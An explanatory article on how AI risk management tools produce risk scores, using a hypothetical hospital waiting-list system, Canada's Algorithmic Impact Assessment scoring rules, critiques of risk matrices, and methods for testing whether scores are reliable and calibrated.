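# Human oversight of AI risk management tools: when a score may decide and when a professional must

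## What AI risk management tools do and who answers for the decision

An AI risk management tool is software that rates the risk of an AI system or recommends controls for it. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a test, an access limit or a check by a person. Companies, hospitals and government agencies run these tools before they buy or switch on an AI system, and some keep them running afterwards. The usual output is a risk score, a number or grade that reflects how much harm the system could do and how likely that harm is. The score falls into a band called the risk level, which determines what the organisation must do next.

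AI risk management tools belong to a wider group that Kaye and Dixon (2023) call "AI governance tools", which includes written guidance, questionnaires, process frameworks and software. In *Risky Analysis*, an international survey for the World Privacy Forum, they warn that a score from such a tool can seem "deceptively simple to interpret".

Organisations automate risk assessment mainly because they have more AI systems than their staff can review. Aldana and Stewart (2026), in *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)*, quote a director whose team had managed to approve six of more than 100 requests. They write for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so the anecdote helps to sell their product, but public bodies describe the same shortage. In New South Wales, Australia, the government's earlier assessment took more than 40 hours and considerable specialist input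 even for harmless uses, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. *Building trust in government AI*, from CSIRO, the national science agency that helped redesign the assessment, adds that manual methods sometimes gave different results for similar uses. Software is faster and applies a uniform procedure, which is useful, but it can also give the same wrong rating every time.

### A hospital buys a waiting-list system

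A hypothetical hospital has 9,000 patients waiting for planned operations. It wants to buy an AI system that reads referral letters and test results and ranks the patients by urgency.

A project manager in the surgery department fills in an intake form covering the system's purpose, the patient data it uses, the people it affects and whether staff can change the order it produces. Only the supplier knows some of the answers, such as which hospitals' records were used to train the model. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a Future of Privacy Forum study that drew on more than 60 companies, found that many have trouble getting such information from suppliers. The project manager may well have to submit the form with some answers missing.

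The team then lists what could go wrong and scores each risk. One risk is that the system ranks patients with thin medical records too low, and that their condition worsens while they wait. Under the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two ratings. Using this method, the hospital's team picks 3 for likelihood, which in the toolkit means a chance of 20% to 50%, and 4 for impact. The score is 12 out of 25, which the hospital's own rules place in Level III of four.

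That 12 is the inherent risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, defines inherent risk as the level before anyone adds new controls. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. For the waiting-list system, the tool recommends running a trial on the hospital's past patients and having a nurse check everyone in the bottom tenth of the list each week. The team expects these controls to bring the likelihood down to 2 and the score to 8. Neither control is in place yet, so the 8 is a forecast.

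A clinical safety specialist acts as the reviewer, the person who checks the tool's assessment against the facts. According to the form, nurses can change the order at any time. The specialist tries the supplier's demonstration version and finds that the list locks from Friday evening to Monday morning. This makes the nurse's check weaker than the team assumed, so the specialist puts the likelihood back to 3 and writes down why. A recorded decision that departs from the tool's output is called an override.

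The file then goes to the medical director, who is the approver, the professional who accepts or refuses the residual risk and answers for that decision. The director has the supplier remove the weekend lock, waits for the trial results and approves the system for orthopaedic surgery only.

The purchase cannot go ahead until the medical director has acted, so the hospital has a human in the loop, meaning that an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. If a nurse must also approve the new waiting-list order each week, that nurse is a human in the loop too. The nurse oversees the waiting-list system, while the medical director oversees the use of the tool that rated it, and a hospital can have either safeguard without the other.

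Automatic clearance means letting a case proceed on the tool's output without human review. The hospital might allow this for a program that suggests meeting times. If the program turned out to copy patients' names from calendars to an outside server, the hospital would have a false clearance, which is a high-risk case cleared as low risk. Australia's federal government does not allow automatic clearance in its own assessments. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, an approving officer must endorse the result even when every inherent risk is rated low. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to adopt the assessment for AI uses covered by the government's policy.

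Monitoring begins once the system is live. If the hospital extends the system to heart surgery, or the supplier replaces the model, the approved assessment no longer matches the system in use. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to validate an assessment again after any material change in scope, usage or operation, and if the assessment changes, someone must approve it again.

### Where the score comes from

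The hospital multiplied two numbers that its own staff had chosen. Most commercial and government tools do more of the work themselves, using one of three methods.

**Weighted questionnaires** turn fixed answers into points. New South Wales requires one for AI uses across its government. According to Digital NSW, the initial assessment takes about 15 minutes and has 16 questions, on matters such as the system's autonomy and the decisions it influences. Built-in scoring then produces a rating of low, medium or high. Agencies previously chose the rating themselves. CSIRO describes further rules in the New South Wales method that flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress, and treat uses inherently involving health or safety as high risk by default. The waiting-list system would presumably be high risk under the health rule alone. The Government of Canada's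 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a similar but longer questionnaire.

A high risk rating can lead to further review. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot rates as high risk, which triggers a privacy impact assessment and cyber security and legal reviews, and the case goes to an AI Review Committee.

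With fixed rules, the same answers always produce the same rating. That rating can still be wrong if an answer is wrong, as when a project manager sincerely but mistakenly believes that nurses can change the order at any time. It can also be wrong if the people who set the weights chose them badly.

**Language models** can read a project's documents and write the assessment. With Credo AI's GAIA, for example, users upload product briefs or project plans, and GAIA drafts answers to the intake questionnaire, then suggests risks and matching controls from the company's libraries. A person can edit, reject or approve each suggestion. According to *Governance at the Speed of AI* (Aldana, 2026), the company wants to automate the documentation, risk identification and control mapping that come before a decision, but not the decision itself.

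*Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an AWS tool that goes on to issue a rating. For each control in a chosen framework, the tool extracts the criteria, collects evidence from design documents, configurations and policies, and judges whether the control is effective. In the worked example, an AI office assistant with access to email, calendars and customer records received an overall rating of Medium, with a pass rate just above 50%. The assessment also produced eight findings of critical severity and seven of high severity. An approver who saw only the overall rating would not have known about those findings.

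A language model may also judge the same file differently from one run to the next, so AWS's tool repeats each evaluation and sends the case to a person when the conclusions vary a lot. Repeating the evaluation does not catch a misreading that recurs on every run.

**Monitors** update a score from live data. OneTrust's *Dynamic Risk Scoring* starts from an event or trend in production, such as unsafe output or drift (a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance). The software adds context about the system's purpose and the workflow it affects, applies the organisation's thresholds and assigns a score. In the hospital, a monitor might show that patients from one clinic have moved down the list since the clinic changed its referral form. A questionnaire completed before the purchase could not have revealed this. But a monitor tracks only what someone chose to measure, and it has no data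 until real patients are on the list.

Microsoft offers software that monitors AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It flags an agent whose sign-ins or access attempts depart from their normal pattern. An administrator who investigates can confirm that an attacker has compromised the agent, which sets its risk level to High, or that the agent is safe, which sets the level to None. The risk level can therefore reflect an administrator's judgement as well as the software's measurements.

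Organisations can combine these methods. For example, a language model can draft the answers to a questionnaire with fixed scoring. The arithmetic is then exact, but the score is based on draft answers that a person may not have checked.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

Whatever the method, an assessment mixes questions that call for different kinds of answer, and a single score conceals the mixture. The hospital's file contains all of these:

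| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient records does the system use? | Factual | The supplier's documents and an inspection of the data connection |
| Can a nurse change the order at the weekend? | Factual | Trying it |
| How likely is the system to rank patients with thin records too low? | Predictive | A trial on past patients, then outcomes after launch |
| Will the nurse's weekly check catch the errors? | Predictive | A test with errors planted in the list |
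| Is a shorter average wait worth a longer wait for some patients? | Value judgement | No test; someone has to decide |
| Which patients should bear the risk while the hospital learns? | Value judgement | No test; someone has to decide |

Predictive questions are harder than factual ones, particularly for new technology. The UK Government toolkit acknowledges that AI projects lack the historical data needed to estimate likelihood, and it advises teams to combine past records, model tests, expert judgement and experiments. But forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so with enough cases an organisation can learn whether its estimates of 20% to 50% are reliable.

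More data will not settle a value judgement. The Digital Transformation Agency makes this point about fairness, which can mean treating similar individuals alike or producing similar outcomes across groups. These aims can conflict. Suppose the hospital ranks everyone by the urgency visible in their records. That treats individuals alike, but patients from districts with few family doctors have less detailed records and may wait longer as a group. To correct for this, the hospital must move other people down the list. Statistics can show how many people would move and how far, but not whether the hospital ought to move them.

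Often somebody has made the value judgement before the hospital opens the tool. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a web version of the office's guidance, has a table of impact levels. The worst level, 5, covers a financial loss above £1 million, staff turnover above 8% and a delay in access of more than 24 hours, which treats the three as equally bad. The delay scale is also useless as it stands for a hospital whose patients wait months, because practically every delay on the waiting list would score 5. Someone at the hospital would have to write a new scale and, in doing so, decide how many extra weeks of pain count as "major".

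Even a procedural rule can reflect a preference for risking one mistake over another. The Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors to choose the higher inherent risk rating when they are uncertain or disagree. That is sensible if missing a danger is worse than conducting an unnecessary review, as most people would say it is.

### Who can accept a risk

A score of 12 can be acceptable to one organisation and unacceptable to another. The UK toolkit accounts for this through risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take, which departmental boards should ideally sign off. CDDO sets out five grades of appetite, from "averse" to "eager", for each type of risk. On fairness, an averse department will not accept any project that may affect people's rights, while an open one will tolerate a possible effect on rights if the benefits outweigh the risks and appropriate controls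 are in place. With the same score, the waiting-list system would fail under the averse policy and might pass under the open one.

Software can compare a risk score of 12 with a limit, but only a person with authority over the hospital's affairs can adopt that limit on its behalf, because accepting a risk is a commitment. The hospital undertakes to expose certain patients to a danger for the sake of a benefit, and to give reasons, pay compensation or change course if things go badly. A board, a court or the patients themselves can demand an explanation from that person. The Digital Transformation Agency likewise says that agencies should not treat its tool as authorising a proposed use of AI, and that they remain responsible for their decisions. Where an AI system has taken an administrative action, the agency must also have someone who can answer questions about it in a court or tribunal.

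A board could settle the value question once by setting a threshold for the tool to apply. This is reasonable for many cases, and automatic clearance depends on it. But the people who set the threshold have then made the judgement, and they answer for every case that passes under it, including cases they did not foresee. Written statements of risk appetite also leave a lot undecided. CDDO's "cautious" grade for fairness permits a project with little chance of significant unfair impact, provided that the benefits outweigh the risk. This does not settle the hospital's original question of whether a shorter average wait outweighs a longer one for patients with thin records.

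A better argument for handing over the decision is that people judge inconsistently and software may forecast harm more accurately. Where tests confirm this, an organisation has good reason to let the tool do much of the factual and predictive work, but better forecasts do not make anyone answerable for accepting the risk. The New South Wales redesign divides the work similarly. CSIRO separates risks inherent in the task from risks created by the design, so that experts in the field can consider whether to pursue a use at all while technical staff work on making it safer.

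Berrick found that companies often struggle to determine whether they have brought a risk within acceptable levels, partly because some risks are subjective and partly because standard measures are missing. An unsure approver may rely on a tool's score instead of judging the risk, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence to the contrary, makes this more likely. If the medical director signs every file at Level II or below without opening it, the hospital is in effect clearing those files automatically. For government decisions that involve AI, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning wherever judgement is required. The same record from an approver would at least let an outsider check whether the approver had considered the risk.

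## How a risk score is calculated

An approver who wants to question a score needs to know how the tool produced it. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a good example because the federal government publishes its questions, scoring rules and source code. Federal departments must complete the assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to pay a benefit or grant a visa.

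### From answers to a risk level

The Government of Canada's questionnaire, as described in May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The mitigation answers, which cover controls such as audit trails, privacy safeguards and consultation, add up to at most 77 points.

If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stays the same. The tool then converts the result to a percentage of the maximum score. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

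Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 92. That is 54.4% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level III. To get the deduction, the department needs 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points the system stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 78.2, or 46.3% of the maximum, which is Level II.

A single mitigation point has lowered a risk score by 13.8 points. In an older version of the tool, a team could earn one point by logging each time staff overrode the system. Such a log is useful, but it does not make a system 15% less dangerous. The rule also applies whether or not a control addresses the risk. Points for consultation and audit trails can lower a score even when it comes mostly from possible harm to health.

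Planned controls can also count toward the score. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central department that maintains the tool, gives two wordings for many mitigation questions. The design-stage wording covers what the team will do, and the later wording covers what it has done. A department must complete the assessment again before launch, and its answers don't have to describe existing controls until then.

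The deduction can move any raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. Level III starts at 51%, or 87 points. To fall into Level II, a score must be no higher than 50%, or 84.5 points, after the deduction, and 84.5 divided by 0.85 is 99.4. The deduction can also change the level for raw scores from 44 to 49 and from 129 to 149. Together, the three ranges cover 40 of the 170 possible scores, or almost a quarter.

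Raw scores of 85 and 86, or 50.3% and 50.9%, fall into a gap between the published bands. An entry on GitHub, where the government keeps the source code, uses an older maximum score of 126 and puts 32 points, or 25.4%, in Level II. If the same rule applies, any score above 50% belongs in Level III, so 85 and 86 can drop a level too.

The Government of Canada's code includes each answer's points in its label, so "item1-3" is an answer worth three points. Anyone can look up a weight, or copy the questionnaire and try different weights. Published results allow a partial check of the deduction. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), reported a raw score of 52 for one system and 35 of the 46 mitigation points then available, or 76%. The system kept its full 52, which is consistent with the rule for mitigation scores below the threshold but does not test the rule for scores above it.

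### Who decides what an answer is worth

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets the weights. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the team responsible and reports that they set each question's points by judging how significant it is compared with the other questions. By this account, the weights come from expert judgement and are not estimated from records of harm.

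In the 2018 proposal *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau called scoring the design team's "greatest challenge". The team had built two scoring systems and considered neither optimal. Corriveau wanted to run as many real cases as possible through the questionnaire to see whether the resulting levels were right.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the weights work in practice. It covers a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment insurance claims. The model predicts whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can close the claims in the last group. The system scored 30 points, of which 18 came from questions about data. Drawing on several data sources added four points, and so did connecting to other IT systems. The effect on claimants' economic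 interests, which the department rated as little to none, added one.

Employment and Social Development Canada could defend that rating. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an earlier, similar model estimated that someone wrongly denied a higher benefit would lose $300 at the median and $900 on average. But $900 may matter a great deal to a person who has been out of work. The secretariat made a value judgement when it gave that loss fewer points than a connection between two computer systems.

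The 30-point assessment also contains two answers that contradict each other. The department received four risk points for answering that the system connects to other IT systems, and one mitigation point for answering that the information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other. The tool correctly added up the points from both answers.

### How mild answers outweigh a grave one

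When points are added together, a low score on one question can offset a high score on another. For example, on a questionnaire of ten questions, each worth zero to four points, a system that could injure someone permanently but has no other weakness would score 4. A room-booking program with one point on every question would score 10 and rank as the greater risk.

The Canadian tool has this property too. Its impact questions cover rights, health, money, reversibility and duration, and are worth 52 points in total. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 30.8% of the maximum, which is Level II. In practice, other answers would add some points, but the system would need more than 30 further points from matters such as data sources and project management to reach Level III.

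Adding up the answers can show when ten minor weaknesses combine into a serious one, and the total depends less on any single mistaken answer. An organisation can keep the total and still guard against a single grave risk by setting a floor, a minimum level that applies whatever the other answers are. The New South Wales rule that treats health uses as high risk by default is such a floor.

Canada's designers have considered alternatives that might have kept serious answers from being hidden in the total. In Corriveau's 2018 proposal, each answer counted towards five scores, including one for the effect on people, businesses and communities. A November 2024 draft, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the AIA tool*, included a question on whether the project was on a list of uses that pose "undue risks" to clients. Such a question could have triggered a minimum rating, but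 the secretariat left it out of the 2025 list of questions.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Government of Canada tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a control if it does not know whether the control exists. It is incautious for risk questions, because an unknown danger gets the same score as the smallest danger listed.

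The effect can be large enough to change a system's level. Suppose the department does not know whether the system with a raw score of 92 uses several data sources or connects to other IT systems, so it enters zero for both. If each of those facts still carries four points, as in the published assessment above, the score falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the system drops to Level II with no controls in place.

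Under the Canadian rule, the supplier's missing answers to the hospital's project manager would make the waiting-list system look safer, so a supplier that withheld details would get a lower risk rating for its product. For risk questions, the Australian rule of choosing the higher rating when in doubt is safer.

Canada's two partial safeguards are the second assessment before launch, by which time the team should know more, and peer review. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) instructs outside experts to check the answers and confirm the level first, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. However, peer review starts at Level II, so no reviewer has to look for missing answers if they have brought a system down to Level I.

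The 2025 question list makes some of the gaps visible by offering an "Unsure" option for whether the training data represent the people the system serves and whether biases in those data could lead to discrimination. Teams that choose it must explain why. Most risk questions still have no such option, so an approver cannot tell whether someone verified a "No" or entered it because nobody knew the answer.

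### How the designers have revised the tool

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had about 57 questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since revised the tool along with the directive that requires it. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the April 2023 revision followed discussions with more than 30 stakeholder groups and added questions on the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also required departments to publish the assessment before launch. The secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had found that the timing of publication was unclear.

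In June 2025 the secretariat made the questions about systems, algorithms and impacts more detailed and gave departments more space to explain their answers. It was responding to feedback from experts inside and outside government. The maximum scores show where the weight moved:

| Area | Previous maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
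| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **126** | **169** |
| **Mitigation score** | **46** | **77** |

Questions about the system and its algorithm rose from 5% to 19% of the available points. The impact questions gained ten points, but their share of the total fell from 33% to 31%. Departments used to rate what the impacts "will likely be" and now rate what they "may be", which should include harms that are possible but not expected. A new question covers the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

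Revisions of this kind make old and new scores hard to compare. The earlier of the two benefit-claim models scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The later one scored 30 but was rated Level I, so it did not need peer review. Its level was lower because the tool's maximum score had risen, and 30 points was now less than a quarter of it. An organisation that tracks its scores over time needs to record the tool's version with each score. If it wants to know whether its risks have grown, it also needs to rescore old cases after the tool changes.

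### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many commercial products use a simpler calculation, like the hospital team's 3 times 4. RiskVision's *Understanding Risk Score Calculations* describes multiplying exposure (impact) by likelihood, each on a scale from 0 to 10. SimpleRisk's *The Risk Formula* documents nine scoring methods, so two organisations can score the same risk differently because they chose different settings. In the AI risk product that HighBond's *Assigning risk score* describes, the score updates automatically only the first time a user selects the ratings. If someone later raises the likelihood and forgets to change the score by hand, the approver sees a score that no longer matches the ratings.

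There is a deeper problem with the multiplication itself. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means that they give an order without giving distances. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Suppose that each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, from a likelihood of 0.01% up to 100% and from a loss of £1,000 up to £10 million:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Ratings multiplied | Expected loss |
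|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 (0.01%) | 5 (£10 million) | 5 | £1,000 |
| Risk B | 3 (1%) | 2 (£10,000) | 6 | £100 |

Risk B gets the higher score, although the expected loss from Risk A is ten times as large. Each step on these scales is a tenfold increase, so the team should add the ratings, which has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. That gives 6 for Risk A and 5 for Risk B, which is the right order. But few organisations design their scales so that every step multiplies by the same factor. On the UK Government's likelihood scale, a 3 means 20% to 50%, and ten times that would exceed 100%.

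Most organisations display these ratings in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a level or a colour. A mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can share a cell. On the UK scales, a 21% chance of losing £1.1 million and a 49% chance of losing £100 million both score 3 × 5, but the expected loss from the second is more than 200 times that from the first.

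A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count values below 0.5 as low. It rates a risk low if both values are low and medium if one of them is high. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, but its expected harm is 0.065. Among risks whose two values add up to 0.75, as these do, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

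Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and frequent ones are mild. This is common, because organisations tend to deal first with hazards that are both frequent and severe. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix agrees with the underlying quantities. Under these conditions, no cell in the lowest likelihood column can have a high rating, however severe the harm. The column includes likelihoods down to zero, so each of its cells contains some risks with almost no expected harm. An organisation may still be right to rate rare catastrophes as high, but the rating then reflects how much it wants to avoid them.

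*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that organisations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, which use ranges of real values and probability distributions. Practitioners have defended matrices. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent and draws decision-makers' attention to the largest risks, and that the discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead when users are inexperienced or biased. Talbot later replied to the critics, objecting mainly to the scope of their work, because studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people feed into it does not show how matrices perform in real use.

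That defence is reasonable for a first screening by a team that knows the system, because the team can notice that a rare catastrophe has landed in a green cell and move it. It is much weaker for a tool that multiplies two entries on a form, because the discussion that Talbot values never takes place. It also does not support using the score to clear cases just below a threshold, where small differences in rank decide the outcome. Neither side has much evidence, and Cox noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

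Full quantification is also difficult, because a team with no data on a new AI system would have to guess the probabilities. Even so, a clinician can dispute a guess of "20% to 50%, affecting up to 300 patients", but can dispute scores of 3 and 4 only if they can see what the scores stand for.

### What a score must disclose

Canada's published results are unusually easy to question because they give the tool's version, every answer and the points for each. This detail lets an outsider find the contradiction about connected systems. The summary at the top is less helpful because it gives the level, the current score, the raw score and the mitigation score, but not the maximum score or the distance to the next level. People were struggling to relate the percentages to the score, which led to the GitHub entry on the level boundaries.

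An organisation that sets up or buys a tool can ask for the following on the page that the approver signs:

| Disclosure | What the approver can ask |
|---|---|
| The score before and after any deduction, the maximum and the nearest threshold | Would the level be the same without the deduction? |
| The points for each answer, with the worst answers first | Has the total hidden one grave harm? |
| Every unknown answer, and the score if each had the worst answer | Could a missing fact change the level? |
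| Which controls exist and which are only planned | Is the team taking credit for something it has not built? |
| The formula, and the real range behind each rating | Does a 3 mean the same to the clinician as to the project manager? |
| The version, who set the weights and when they last changed them | Did anyone with knowledge of this kind of harm choose these weights? |

The entry for the department that did not know about its data sources or system connections would show Level II, 84 points out of 169, no deduction, and two unknown answers that could add eight points and raise the system to Level III. The approver would then know which two facts to find out before signing.

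## Testing whether a score can be relied on

A tool can disclose its formula, its weights and every answer and still give the wrong score. An organisation can test for this in five ways: run the same case again, give it to different assessors, run it through different tools, compare the scores with outcomes or expert findings, and change one relevant fact to see whether the score changes as it should.

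Repeat runs and comparisons between assessors or tools measure reliability, the degree to which the same case gets the same score. These tests are fairly easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer, but for the same reason they cannot show that a score is right.

### Repeating the same case

A questionnaire with fixed scoring passes this test by design, but a language model may not. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which models examined the same software code three times and named the type of security flaw. The most consistent model gave three identical answers for 82% of the samples in one dataset, while the least consistent did so for 8% in another. A risk management tool may be more consistent, because choosing one of four risk levels is easier than choosing from a long list of flaw types, but a buyer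 has to measure this.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much steadier results in a clinical study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Four language models judged how safely chatbots had responded to simulated users, many of them at some risk of suicide. Each model judged the same 90 conversations five times. Agreement between a model's five runs was 0.92 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

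People can give different scores when they rate the same thing twice. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide what to repair first. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rescore two flaws they had scored nine months earlier. 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one flaw, and 51 of the 118 ratings changed.

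Repeat runs should each start from a fresh session and include cases close to a threshold. A difference of two points out of 25 between runs may not matter for a system that scores 4, but it can change the risk level of one that scores 12.

### Comparing assessors

Suppose two assessors independently rate the same 100 AI systems as high risk or not:

| | B: high risk | B: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
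| **A: high risk** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **A: not high risk** | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 84 of the 100 systems, but chance alone would produce about 70.5% agreement because most of the systems are not high risk. If each assessor picked 18 systems at random to rate "high", both would say "high" for about 3 systems (0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2%) and "not high" for about 67 (0.82 × 0.82 = 67.2%).

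Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the assessors achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.84 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705), or 0.46, so the assessors achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 26 systems in the table that at least one assessor rated as high risk, both gave that rating to only 10. If A worked alone, A would pass eight systems that B considers high risk.

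Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial". Related measures for larger groups include Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which Bentley and colleagues used. A group figure can hide low agreement between some raters or on some categories. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU AI Act into three categories and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, but Cohen's kappa for individual pairs and categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Agreement was lowest on identifying risk sources specific to AI, which took the most judgement. The paper also warns that agreement among people with the same professional background shows consistency, not that they have read the law correctly.

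The CVSS study helps explain why assessors disagree. In its main survey, 196 users scored common types of flaw. For each of the five flaws tested, users split roughly 60 to 40 on whether an attack could affect anything beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Another admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score.

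Wunder and colleagues found that users with more years of CVSS experience did not answer more questions correctly. Users who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. An organisation with the same problem should probably rewrite its worst questions and put the guidance next to them before looking for more experienced assessors.

Training may also help raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, three expert raters agreed so poorly that only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the chatbots' responses. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreements were systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues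 reached an agreement of 0.77 after training on a shared set of rules. However, they all worked for one company, which may have made them more alike, and the two studies used different material and measures. Even these trained clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply, and their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

### When a decision tool guides the assessor

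Fixed rules ensure that the same answers always produce the same score, but people may still answer the questions differently. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) examines this problem using a web tool that classifies AI systems under the EU AI Act. The Act bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency from certain others. The tool asks questions and derives the system's category from the answers, using logic that two legal experts had checked.

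The study involved 78 employees of one global company. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool by themselves. Ten of the observed group answered a follow-up survey, and five said they felt confident applying the scheme with the tool's help.

The researchers saw several practitioners misread key terms and reach the wrong category. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, some considered possible misuse of their system instead of its intended use. The term "safety component" was also easy to misread, because the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without realizing it.

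Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU product law requires an outside body to assess the system. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of about 20 laws. Only six of the 67 opened the contact details for an expert, although survey respondents rated access to one very highly.

Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the 67 classifications with reference answers, so nobody knows how many were wrong. But the study shows that people can complete a legally checked questionnaire and still get the wrong result. A buyer of such a tool should therefore ask how often typical users reach the right category, as well as whether lawyers have approved the logic.

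### Comparing tools

The four language models in the clinical study agreed with one another at 0.78, well below the 0.92 to 0.98 agreement between repeat runs of the same model. For example, five runs of GPT-5.2 agreed at 0.93, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed at only 0.73. The models differed in consistent ways that repeat runs of a single model could not reveal.

Replacing a single component can change a tool's scores. Automated security scanners attack a language model and report how many attacks succeed, and a component called the evaluator classifies each attack as a success or failure. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that changing the evaluator could move the reported scores by up to 33% in either direction. In the widely used scanner Garak, 22 of 25 attack categories were unstable in this way. A supplier that replaces such a component has in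 effect released a different tool, even if it keeps the same name.

When two tools put a system at opposite ends of the scale, at least one is wrong, and a person should look at the case. Agreement is only some evidence that both are right, because the tools may share a mistake if they run on the same underlying model or on models that learned from similar text.

### Comparing scores with outcomes and expert findings

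Calibration is the match between stated risk and how often harm, or a confirmed high-risk finding, actually follows. If a tool gives 100 systems a 20% chance of a serious problem, about 20 of them should turn out to have one. Suppose an organisation has experts examine 200 systems that its tool has already rated:

| Tool's stated chance of a serious problem | Systems | Problems expected | Problems confirmed |
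|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 21 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 |

This tool ranks the groups correctly, since the confirmed rates rise from 12% to 35% to 75%, but it understates the risk at every level. A manager who automatically clears the bottom group would expect a problem in one system out of 20, when about one out of eight has one. The organisation could correct the tool by treating its "5%" as 12%, and would then need to test the correction on new cases.

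A score such as 12 out of 25 is not a frequency, so nobody can check its calibration until the organisation has recorded what happened to many systems with that score.

Outcomes are the best check on a score, but they come slowly and serious harms are rare. They also depend on how people respond to the score. If a high score leads the hospital to remove the weekend lock from its waiting-list system, and no patient then comes to harm, the score may still have been right. Organisations therefore often need to check scores against expert findings instead. The experts should examine each system without seeing its score, and their sample must include systems that the tool rated low, because any that it wrongly cleared will be in that group.

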